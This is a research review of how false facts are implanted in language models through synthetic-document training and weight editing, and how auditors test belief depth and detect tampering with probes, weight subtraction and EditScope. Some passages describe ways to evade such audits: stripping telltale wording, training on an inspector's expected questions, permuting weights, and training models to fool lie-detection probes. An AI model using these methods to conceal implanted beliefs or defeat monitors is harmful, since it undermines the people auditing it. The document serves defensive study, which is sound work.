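Some safety experiments work only if a model accepts a false account of its situation. A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, so an experimenter may want it to believe that nobody is testing it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) lists other uses for false beliefs, such as building deliberately flawed models for testing auditing methods and replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. All of these uses require the model to do more than repeat the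 false claim when asked.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They measure generality (whether the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly connected to it), robustness (whether it keeps the claim under scrutiny and argument), and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. Measuring the first two requires only the model's answers. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it acts as though the claim were true.

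### Documents from a world where the claim is true

Synthetic document fine-tuning begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. One false claim that Slocum and colleagues used is that financial traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. In the description, all of which is invented, a Dr. Elena Marconi made the discovery in 2018, brain scans and a study of 14 million trades support it, and a Swiss hedge fund profited from it.

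A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It comes up with specific documents of each kind, then writes and revises them. For their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, at a cost of roughly $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. They then trained a finished chat model to predict the text, much as developers do in a model's original training. Rowan Wang, one of the team, wrote the first version of this procedure, which Anthropic's research blog described in April 2025.

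Belief depth depends heavily on how varied the documents are. When the researchers kept the total at 40,000 but used paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions that required it to connect the claim with other knowledge. Two models can therefore give the same answer to a direct question and differ greatly in belief depth.

How realistic the training documents are matters much less. Crediting the claims to famous institutions instead of invented ones made no difference. Even a notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, weakened belief in only the most implausible claims. When asked, the original model could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still changed its answers. Filling the training text with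 warnings would therefore not reliably protect a model.

The false claims usually took hold after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, and the least plausible needed the most. One of these was that 94% of code reviewers skip any section marked "ignore below". With the same amount of training, 80% of answers fitted this claim when the researchers used 40,000 different documents about it, compared with 50% when they repeated 2,000 documents.

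A model trained on the synthetic documents alone tends to bring up the claim when nobody has asked about it. One model was taught, falsely, that an advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. It mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues added 40,000 ordinary web pages to the training text. They also put a fixed marker at the start of each synthetic document and did not train the model to predict the marker. The model learned to raise the topic mainly after the marker, which users never type. Both measures make the falsehood harder to notice without strongly reducing the model's belief in it.

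### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. They sorted the claims by how hard each should be for the model to accept.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days and never imposed the tariffs |
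| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and heals its own cracks |
| Blatant falsehood | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

The researchers compared prompting, editing and document training as ways of implanting each claim. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions and the researchers used the best one, which left the weights unchanged. For editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and wrote them into the weights with AlphaEdit, which is designed to preserve ordinary knowledge.

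### Does the claim reach related questions?

The first group of tests covers the claim only indirectly. For the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, one downstream task was to write the software for a smart oven, and a question about causal implications concerned safety rules in commercial kitchens. A third test was a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of guesses, of a bakery's yearly equipment maintenance cost, which would be higher if the claim were true because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer was consistent with the false claim or with the truth.

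Prompting and document training both passed these tests for most claims, although neither reliably made models use blatant falsehoods in downstream tasks. AlphaEdit largely failed all three tests.

The published answers about Fibonacci ratios show the difference. One question asked whether a master's course in finance should include more psychology. The prompted and document-trained models both recommended it and cited Dr. Marconi, while the edited model set out both sides and never mentioned the false discovery. Another question asked for the yearly tuition income of courses in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with finance. The document-trained model estimated $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the edited model $23.4 million. These are single answers, so the totals prove little, but an inspector who compared only the totals could miss that the prompted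 model had mentioned the false discovery in its reasoning.

AlphaEdit fails partly because, like ROME, it keys each edit to the last token of the subject's name, where the activations also reflect everything earlier in the sentence. A short edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" does not identify the amendment, so the model cannot connect it to the rest of the story. A longer sentence names the Kansas vote and the year, but then the edit becomes tied to the surrounding words as well. The researchers tried many rewordings of each claim, but adding more did not consistently improve the results.

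The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method was designed to edit single associations, not to implant stories several paragraphs long. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a one-sentence edit like PoisonGPT's would fail equally badly. However, Chen and colleagues used ROME to implant obscure medical claims one at a time, and those claims also carried over poorly to questions that used them in another form.

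### Does it survive a challenge?

Prompting did well on the related questions, so those tests alone cannot show that a method has changed the model's knowledge. The second group of tests challenges the claim. In one, the instructions told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the error in a passage that agreed with the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns.

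| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Used the claim, except blatant falsehoods | Mostly did not use it | Used the claim, except blatant falsehoods |
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Used the claim | Mostly did not use it | Used the claim |
| Told to distrust its training | Belief fell substantially | Failed | Belief fell slightly |
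| Asked to find the error | Often found it | Failed | Usually missed it, except in the least plausible claims |
| Four-turn debate | Often gave up the claim | Failed | Mostly kept the claim |

The three kinds of model responded differently when challenged about the Kansas vote, in which voters rejected the amendment. When told to distrust its training, the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information". The prompted model gave the true result and described its answer as a correction. The edited model also gave the true result, as if it had never been edited. In the debate, the document-trained model defended the false result to the end and added reasons for it, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model conceded that its account was "problematic" but never fully withdrew it.

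The debate was not a severe test in this case because Claude 4 Sonnet never told the document-trained model that the amendment had failed. It argued instead that such a narrow margin could not have had such immediate legal effects, which is a weak argument against a vote that had supposedly happened.

Blatant falsehoods held up worst. The model trained to believe in inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage stating it. Slocum and colleagues also showed models the complete true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely, and neither prompting nor document training did well on blatant falsehoods.

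Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in the false claims. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before answering. They asked it for up to 30 steps of thought, told it to take anywhere from five seconds to a working day, and forced it to produce a set number of tokens. Past about 1,200 tokens, the model only repeated itself. It switched sides between the start and end of its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

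Evidence had a much greater effect than argument. In one experiment, the altered model appeared to run a web search that returned the true description, and its belief in the false claims fell substantially. But when the unaltered model received the false description from the search, it usually adopted the falsehood to a similar degree. An inspector therefore learns little when a model changes its answer after reading a document, because an unaltered model may do the same.

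Larger models do not seem to be better protected against implanted falsehoods. In families with 1 to 72 billion weights, they held the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller models did. The method also worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose weights are secret, when the researchers used invented conversations instead of documents. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on more capable ones.

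### The judge's part in the score

All these results depend on Claude 4 Sonnet's judgments, and the rules it followed differed between tests. In most tests, the researchers discarded any answer that did not clearly fit either version. They told the judge to count an answer that left out the false claim as agreeing with the truth in the causal implications test, but to mark such an answer as ambiguous in the Fermi estimates test.

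Suppose 10 of 100 answers clearly use the false claim, 10 clearly use the true fact, and 80 mention neither. If the researchers discard the 80, the model's belief rate is 50%. If they count the 80 as agreeing with the truth, it is 10%. Rates from different tests are therefore not comparable, although comparing methods on the same test is reasonable.

Discarded answers also complicate the results for events after the knowledge cutoff. The document-trained model refused to answer direct questions about these events 20% of the time, and the unaltered model refused 50% of the time. The scores exclude these refusals. The unaltered model also agreed with many of the false versions. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the false versions, in which those events did not happen, seemed more likely. A high score in this class is therefore weak evidence that training implanted anything.

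The questions can also hint at the claim. One of the Fibonacci tasks included the remark that human traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. The judge had instructions not to mistake cooperation with the question for belief, but a language model can get that distinction wrong. Claude models also wrote most of the training documents and argued the other side in the debates, so any blind spot they share could affect several stages of the experiment.

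### Beliefs or tendencies

Critics of these measurements argue that a language model has no well-defined beliefs, only a collection of tendencies that resemble belief, and that each test picks up different tendencies. Putting a false claim in a model's instructions presumably does not change what the model has learned, so they argue that if a model prompted this way scores well on a test, the test is giving a false positive.

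Slocum and colleagues' own results partly support this. They told a model to pretend that a false description was true, and it scored well on direct and multiple-choice questions. Its score fell when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, and fell again in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, while the document-trained model kept many of its subtle falsehoods and false past events. Tests under pressure therefore distinguish pretending from document training better than direct questions do, but they may not distinguish every kind of role-play from belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites an argument that role-play is the best way to understand everything a chatbot says. If that is right, the difference between role-play and belief is one of degree.

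Other researchers have found that claims learned from documents spread less than Slocum and colleagues' results suggest. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, found that training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed their attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in their behaviour on downstream tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions did influence a downstream task. The synthetic documents dealt with contested social questions, where a change shows up as sentiment, so the result may not apply to a plain factual claim such as a baking temperature.

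Differences in training methods may explain some of the disagreement. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), document training reliably changed answers to direct questions, but the claim often failed to appear in downstream tasks. The researchers made the claim more available by leaving out the marker and the ordinary web pages, which Slocum and colleagues had added to stop models from mentioning their claims too often. Someone implanting a falsehood may therefore have to choose between one that influences many answers and one that the model rarely mentions.

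A model can also pass the belief-depth tests but fail to act on the belief in a new situation. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it. Models that learn to do this sometimes become dishonest or harmful in unrelated settings. Telling a model during training that the exploits are acceptable prevents this spread, so Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea beforehand by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

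The model then expressed this view much more often than the original did, on direct questions, related tasks, hostile instructions and debates adapted from Slocum and colleagues' tests. But after it learned to reward hack, it behaved worse than models that had never read the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour in separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. In a further experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a link the model did not already have, shaped its later behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more predictably than they can override an old one. They studied an attitude rather than a fact, but teaching a model that Gagarin was the first man on the moon also means overriding what it has learned.

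Scores are even harder to interpret when a model has been trained to do well on them. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special part of its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, and then tested it with facts it had not seen. On simple questions, the original model used the new fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Under repeated challenge, however, this model gave up its claims more readily than models that were each trained on documents about a single fact.

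The researchers then rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning its source. This raised its scores on several tests, but they warn that the scores are harder to trust because the reward closely matched their main measure of belief. Someone who wanted a falsehood to survive inspection could similarly train the model on the questions an inspector is likely to ask.

### Cross-examining a suspect model

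An inspector who suspects that a particular claim was implanted can use the same tests. If the model states the claim when asked directly but relies on the true fact in a calculation, code or a critique, the contradiction suggests a shallow change. For example, a model edited to say that cakes bake at 450°F might still write oven software that defaults to 350°F. Contradictions do not prove tampering, because ordinary models also answer inconsistently about things they know poorly, but they are more suspicious when the fact is well known.

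A deeply implanted claim is much harder to recognize as implanted. The model uses it consistently, defends it and invents further support, so its answers may look just like those of a model that picked up a common misconception in its original training. An inspector can still find that the claim is false by checking an outside source, but cross-examination will not reveal who put it there. Whether the claim is deeply implanted or not, the inspector has to know what it is before testing for it. Slocum and colleagues could ask about smart ovens and bakery budgets only because they had written the false world in which cakes bake at 450°F.

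General benchmarks would not raise that first suspicion. Sutradhar and Roger tested their models, including those trained on documents about a single false fact, on MMLU, school mathematics problems and difficult science questions. All the scores were within noise of the original model's. The larger MMLU losses in Tian and Rizoiu's models may have come from narrower, more repetitive training text.

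Another of Sutradhar and Roger's tests did detect a side effect. They asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real or fictional, and measured the probability the model gave to "real". The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and names they had made up, such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. An inspector could run this test without suspecting any particular claim, but would need access to the probabilities and a reference model to know what is normal. A poor result would not identify the false fact.

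Slocum and colleagues found that asking a document-trained model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs often led it to name the implanted claim. This did not mean that the model doubted the claim. When they asked models what information they had recently been trained on, the models named the implanted topic about as often whether the question called the information true or false. The question about surprising beliefs probably worked because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. An implanter could remove this clue by rewriting the documents, and Slocum and colleagues advise researchers who build models for auditing exercises to keep such language out.

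## Reading belief from a model's activations

An inspector who has a model's weights can examine its activations as well as its answers. Slocum and colleagues used a truth probe for the third part of their belief-depth measure. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations for a statement and estimates whether the model treats it as true.

### How a truth probe works

Training a probe starts with statements already labelled true or false. Researchers run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that earlier tokens are unsuitable because only the end of a sentence can reflect all of it. The probe receives only these activations, not the text.

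Most truth probes use logistic regression:

p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

- x is the list of activations for the statement.
- w is a list of the same length, which training has to find. Multiplying the matching numbers in w and x and adding the results gives w·x.
- b is a constant, also found in training.
- σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p reads as the probability that the statement is true.

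Training adjusts w and b to make −log p small for the true statements and −log(1 − p) small for the false ones. The model itself does not change. The direction of w is called a truth direction, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie along it.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and training the probe has found w = (2, −1) and b = −1. "Paris is in France" has the activations (1.5, 0.5), so w·x + b is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82. "Paris is in Japan" has (−0.5, 1.0), which gives −3 and a p of 0.05. Now someone trains the model on documents that place Paris in Japan, and the activations for that sentence move to (1.2, 0.4). The sum becomes 1.0 and p rises to 0.73, so the probe now labels the falsehood true, even though w and b have not changed.

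### The standard probe

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on activations from layer 35 of the altered Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false statements. Each statement paired a description from DBpedia, a public database, with a right or wrong category. For example, a defunct Colombian airline could be categorized correctly as a company or incorrectly as an artist. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can nearly always separate 200 examples perfectly, even if what it detects is unrelated to truth. They therefore checked that the probe also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

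They then wrote two-option questions about each implanted fact, with one false option and one true option, and counted how often the probe labeled the false answer true and the true answer false. For claims implanted by document training, it did so at a high rate in every class except the blatant falsehoods. If an inspector had used this probe to check the false story that Kansas voters had removed abortion rights, it would probably have labeled the story true and the real result false.

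Prompting misled the probe in much the same way. When the instructions also warned the model that it had learned something false, the probe's readings fell more for prompted claims than for trained ones, so they depend partly on the rest of the prompt. The probe also seems not to have carried over well from multiple-choice questions to ordinary chat exchanges. When the researchers put the claims into chat form, it scored many of the false versions higher than the true ones, even in the unaltered model.

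Slocum and colleagues identify prompting and document training as the methods that inverted the probe. After a cruder change, such as a one-sentence edit made with AlphaEdit or ROME, the probe might still classify the original fact as true. The model's answers would then contradict the probe, which would be a useful clue for an inspector who already suspected that fact.

### A probe trained to catch implants

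The standard probe was trained on ordinary facts. A stricter test is to train a probe directly on implanted falsehoods and see whether any direction in the activations can separate them from true statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same document training for both, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a linear probe on the layer 15 activations for 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each topic had been the test. To succeed, the probe had to find one direction that marked implanted falsehoods as false and true statements as true on a topic it had never seen.

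This adversarial probe caught most of the false facts. It missed every event dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. These were the most plausible claims. The original training text contained nothing to contradict the false versions of events after the cutoff, so the model presumably had no earlier knowledge that conflicted with them. A false claim about the moon landing would conflict with a great deal of earlier knowledge, so a probe of this kind would have a better chance of catching it than a false claim about a recent coalition government.

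The researchers conclude that no linear method can tell the missed facts apart from genuine knowledge. That is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports, since one might have found a difference at another layer or with more training topics. The experiment also used an 8-billion-weight model, much smaller than the one in their other tests, to save computing time.

### Disbelieved, or only synthetic?

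When the adversarial probe flags a claim, that does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves it. Document training exposes the model to tens of thousands of machine-written texts, which have their own vocabulary and come after all its other training data. Either trait could affect the activations. A probe that learned to detect that effect would reliably flag implanted falsehoods without measuring belief.

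The researchers included the 20 implanted true facts to make sure the probe was not merely detecting synthetic text. These facts came from the same kind of synthetic documents at the same stage of training, so a probe that did so would have called them false and lost accuracy. The researchers used the 20 untouched facts to check that the probe still recognised ordinary knowledge. When they removed the implanted true facts, the probe became better at catching false events from before the cutoff, which shows that document training does leave traces. Even then, all the false events after the cutoff and some of those before it still passed as genuine.

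The controls did not remove every such clue. To see what the probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. People can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the text that activates it. They compared the probe's direction with each feature and examined the 20 strongest matches, positive or negative. Some were features a truth probe should use. Features for conspiracy theories, wrong geography (Toronto as the capital of Canada) and impossible hypotheticals (a snail crawling round the moon) all counted against a claim.

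Two others had little to do with truth. They responded to things that are statistically normal or to cautious, conventional choices, and both counted in favour of a claim. The researchers suspect that the probe relied on the words of surprise that appear often in the synthetic documents. Their warning that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief therefore applies to their own probe. This matters less for inspecting a model than for studying belief, because traces of synthetic text are also evidence of tampering.

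### The labels an inspector does not have

The researchers trained the adversarial probe on 59 topics in the altered model, with each claim labeled true or false. These included up to 20 falsehoods the researchers had implanted themselves. An inspector wouldn't have these labels for a suspect model, because labeling the implanted falsehoods requires already having found them.

An inspector with the weights could try implanting known true and false facts in a copy of the suspect model, training a probe on them, and applying it to the suspected claim. At the researchers' price of about $80 for each fact's documents, 40 facts would cost roughly $3,200 before any training. Youssef and colleagues' detector transferred between versions of the same model. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether their probe would transfer this way, and it might not if the attacker's documents differed much from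 the inspector's.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which needs no labelled statements. It estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes more likely in the final output. They measured how strongly "false", "wrong", "mistaken" and similar words surfaced while a model processed a claim. In the original Qwen3-8B, these words surfaced much more than usual when the instructions contained a false fact. In a copy trained on documents about one false fact, they still surfaced for other falsehoods but not for the implanted one, so the readout failed to detect it.

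### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

If a false fact changes how a model represents related statements, an inspector might detect the change without asking about the fact itself. An informal experiment used a probe to look for such changes in two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. The probe was trained on true and false translations of Spanish words and averaged 93.5% accuracy on the 8-billion-weight model. The experiment then used synthetic documents to implant one of three claims: a wrong way of baking cakes, the discovery of a dwarf planet in 2024, or the idea that arithmetic results depend on where you are.

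The experiment compared the probe's average readings from before and after training. For each claim, it took these readings on 20 statements that the claim would make more likely and on 20 negations of such statements. For example, the discovery of a new dwarf planet would make it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula.

| Implanted claim | Weights | Reading for the claim itself | Change for likelier statements | Change for their negations |
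|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3 billion | 0.27 → 0.80 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking | 8 billion | 0.09 → 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | 0.94 → 0.99 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | 0.85 → 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Local arithmetic | 3 billion | 0.68 → 0.89 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Local arithmetic | 8 billion | 0.40 → 0.94 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, the probe's readings for related statements generally moved in the direction the implanted claim implied. In the larger model, they clearly did so only for arithmetic. The smaller model's readings also shifted for unrelated statements, so the pattern of changes would not have clearly identified the implanted claim. The probe rated the dwarf planet claim at 0.85 or more before any training, so a high reading for it would not have been evidence of tampering.

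Training on the false documents also narrowed the gap between the average readings for plainly true and plainly false statements. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue left it unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning, with no planted falsehoods, narrowed it to 0.75. A narrow gap alone therefore cannot distinguish a model trained on falsehoods from one trained on mathematics.

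### Do probes measure belief?

All of these results rely on the assumption that a truth probe detects something like belief, which Levinstein and Herrmann dispute. They rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell using activations from the 30-billion-weight LLaMA. At the last layer, it labelled 82.6% of scientific statements correctly. When they negated statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 52.6%.

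They also tested a method that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give them probabilities, p₁ and p₂, that minimise:

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. The probe met both conditions almost perfectly, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers tested, it had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation.

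Their deeper objection would apply even if probes were more accurate. People can label only uncontroversial statements, and among those, many properties go together with truth. A probe might respond to "true and easy to verify online", "commonly believed" or "asserted in textbooks", and score just as well. An implanted falsehood can have some of these properties without being true. After training on 40,000 documents that assert a claim, a model could well represent it as widely stated, and a probe that had learned to detect that property would classify the claim as true.

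The probe's probability is also not the model's own degree of confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. Likewise, a probe may extract information that the model never uses.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered several of these points in *The Geometry of Truth* by using cleaner statements and larger models, and by training probes on statements together with their opposites. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy in LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark also showed that the probes were not just detecting likely text, since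 some true negated sentences are improbable.

To test whether the model uses the information a probe detects, Marks and Tegmark shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction and checked whether its verdict on a statement changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it labels a true one. For this test they preferred a simpler probe than logistic regression, whose direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, with training on statements about cities and their negations, the simpler probe scored 0.85 for changing verdicts from false to true, and logistic regression scored 0.33. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, scored 0.70, although it classified truth poorly. This makes a changed verdict weaker evidence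 that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also concede that they cannot use their simple statements to distinguish truth from common belief, the distinction that matters for an implanted falsehood.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate where the model can be expected to know the answer, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. They suggest starting with true beliefs and, once the method works, extending it to systematically false ones, the stage needed to find an implanted falsehood.

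Later work disagrees about whether models represent truth the same way across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that truth directions for different tasks lie nearly at right angles, so that a probe trained on one task would be useless on another, and that training on more than 40 datasets largely overcomes this. It argues that general and subject-specific directions exist side by side. It also credits a 2024 study with explaining why probes fail on negation, by showing that truth occupies two dimensions instead of one. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), that study's classifier reached 94% accuracy on clear-cut statements in Llama 3 8B, which is still too inaccurate to check millions of statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. *The Trilemma of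 Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in existing probes and proposes a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

The most direct recent test concerns lying, where a model says one thing and its activations may show another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. When prompts induced the lies, all four worked better on more capable models, across 31 open models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. According to an online summary of the paper, most earlier models built for this purpose did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. On the 13 models, both probes became much less accurate, as did a detector that used output probabilities. Only a judge that read the written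 reasoning remained accurate, at 82% averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because the selection favoured beliefs that show up in reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Probes can also fail when a model is role-playing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who assert falsehoods, and reports such failures along with spurious correlations. An attacker can also train a model to evade a probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes one trained to evade the paper's activation readout, and recommends using such a readout as one signal among several in an audit.

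### What a probe result licenses

An inspector can draw these conclusions:

- If the probe works on held-out topics and formats, the model's activations carry information that separates true from false statements of that kind.
- If the model asserts a claim that the probe reads as false, the claim deserves further questioning. It may be a shallow edit, an instruction in the prompt or a role.
- If one validated probe gives opposite readings for the same statement in the suspect model and a reference model, something has changed how the model processes that statement.

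The inspector cannot conclude any of the following:

- A reading of "true" does not show that the claim is true, or that nobody implanted it.
- A reading of "false" does not prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The probe may have detected synthetic text, an unfamiliar format or a "not".
- A reading of 0.9 does not mean that the model is 90% confident.
- A clean result on the statements tested says nothing about a fact that nobody thought to test.

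## Searching weights and activations without a suspected fact

Truth probes and targeted questions both require a specific claim to test. An inspector who doesn't suspect one can instead look for traces that the alteration left in the model. What the inspector can learn from these traces depends on how the falsehood was implanted and whether the inspector has a reference model.

### Subtracting the original weights

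A mismatched file hash shows only that a file has changed. An inspector who has the original model can find where by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's. After a ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix, where every row is a multiple of the same row. MEMIT and AlphaEdit leave this pattern in several matrices when they change a single fact. AlphaEdit protects the model's answers to ordinary questions, but subtracting the weights still reveals the change.

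The difference also holds information about the fact. ROME's update is the column Λ multiplied by the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Multiplying that row by C, which the inspector can estimate from Wikipedia text as ROME does, gives a multiple of the subject's key, k. The inspector could then run a long list of names through the model and look for the one whose key points in the same direction. The column is a multiple of v − Wk, the change in output the edit had to make, so the words it makes more likely should include the new answer. In principle, the inspector can recover most of the edit without first suspecting a particular fact, as long as the subject is on the list.

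### When other training has changed the weights too

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions that legitimately differ from the original in nearly every matrix. If someone has both edited and fine-tuned a model, the edited matrix differs from the original by F + E, where F comes from the fine-tuning and E from the edit. Singular value decomposition splits this difference into rank-one pieces ordered by size. If E is much larger than anything in F, it will appear as the largest piece. If E is about the same size as the pieces of F, the decomposition will mix them and no piece will match the edit. A low-rank difference is not a warning sign either, because LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, adds only a low-rank change to each matrix.

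The inspector can still translate the largest pieces of the weight difference into words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on versions of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. For instance, one version gave a fixed reply, and another took a negative view of one person. Their strongest method estimated which output words each main direction of the weight difference favours. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the top ten words.

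That score is for comparing methods and cannot detect anything by itself, because computing it requires knowing the right word in advance. An inspector would have to pick that word out of many lists, which would also include words that come from harmless training. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts with normal answers and found that refusal words that had seemed to indicate one backdoor did not.

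An attacker can also defeat a subtraction by reordering a feed-forward network's intermediate numbers consistently in both of its matrices. The model's answers stay the same, but the subtraction compares the wrong numbers with each other. In the experiments, this hid the backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from methods that compare activations or outputs. The activation and output methods failed when training had penalised the model for making the backdoor's words more likely on ordinary prompts, so no method resisted both tricks. If the attacker only reordered the numbers, an inspector who suspected it could match them up again.

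*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a separate network to predict which of a model's matrices changed during fine-tuning. This could narrow the search, but it does not reveal what the model learned.

### Tracing a rank-one edit from the altered matrix

The detector that picks out ROME edits by their unusually high probabilities needs a candidate fact to check. The same research group dropped that requirement in a later method called EditScope, which Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, describe. It treats the altered matrix itself as the input:

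1. Make hundreds of example edits to a model, and keep the altered matrix and the new answer from each.
2. Put one of these matrices into the model and feed the model five made-up tokens, which are the same every time.
3. Train the other weights in one layer until the model responds with the new answer that belongs to whichever matrix is in place.
4. Insert the suspect matrix and read the response.

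Youssef and colleagues trained on 600 example edits covering 20 relations, such as a person's mother tongue. They tested on other edits with the same relations and on edits with 11 relations absent from the training examples. The table gives the percentage of cases in which EditScope produced the right new answer.

| Editing method | Model | Relations in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
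| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

With the corrected version of ROME, accuracy on familiar relations was between 88.5% and 99.7%. The method fails almost completely on edits made with AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the new answer being much less prominent in the matrix after an AlphaEdit edit.

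They also trained a simple classifier to identify the relation. With five relations to choose from, it was right 92.2% of the time for GPT-J and 78.6% for Llama 3. With 30, its accuracy fell to 57.2% and 26.6%, compared with 3.6% for guessing.
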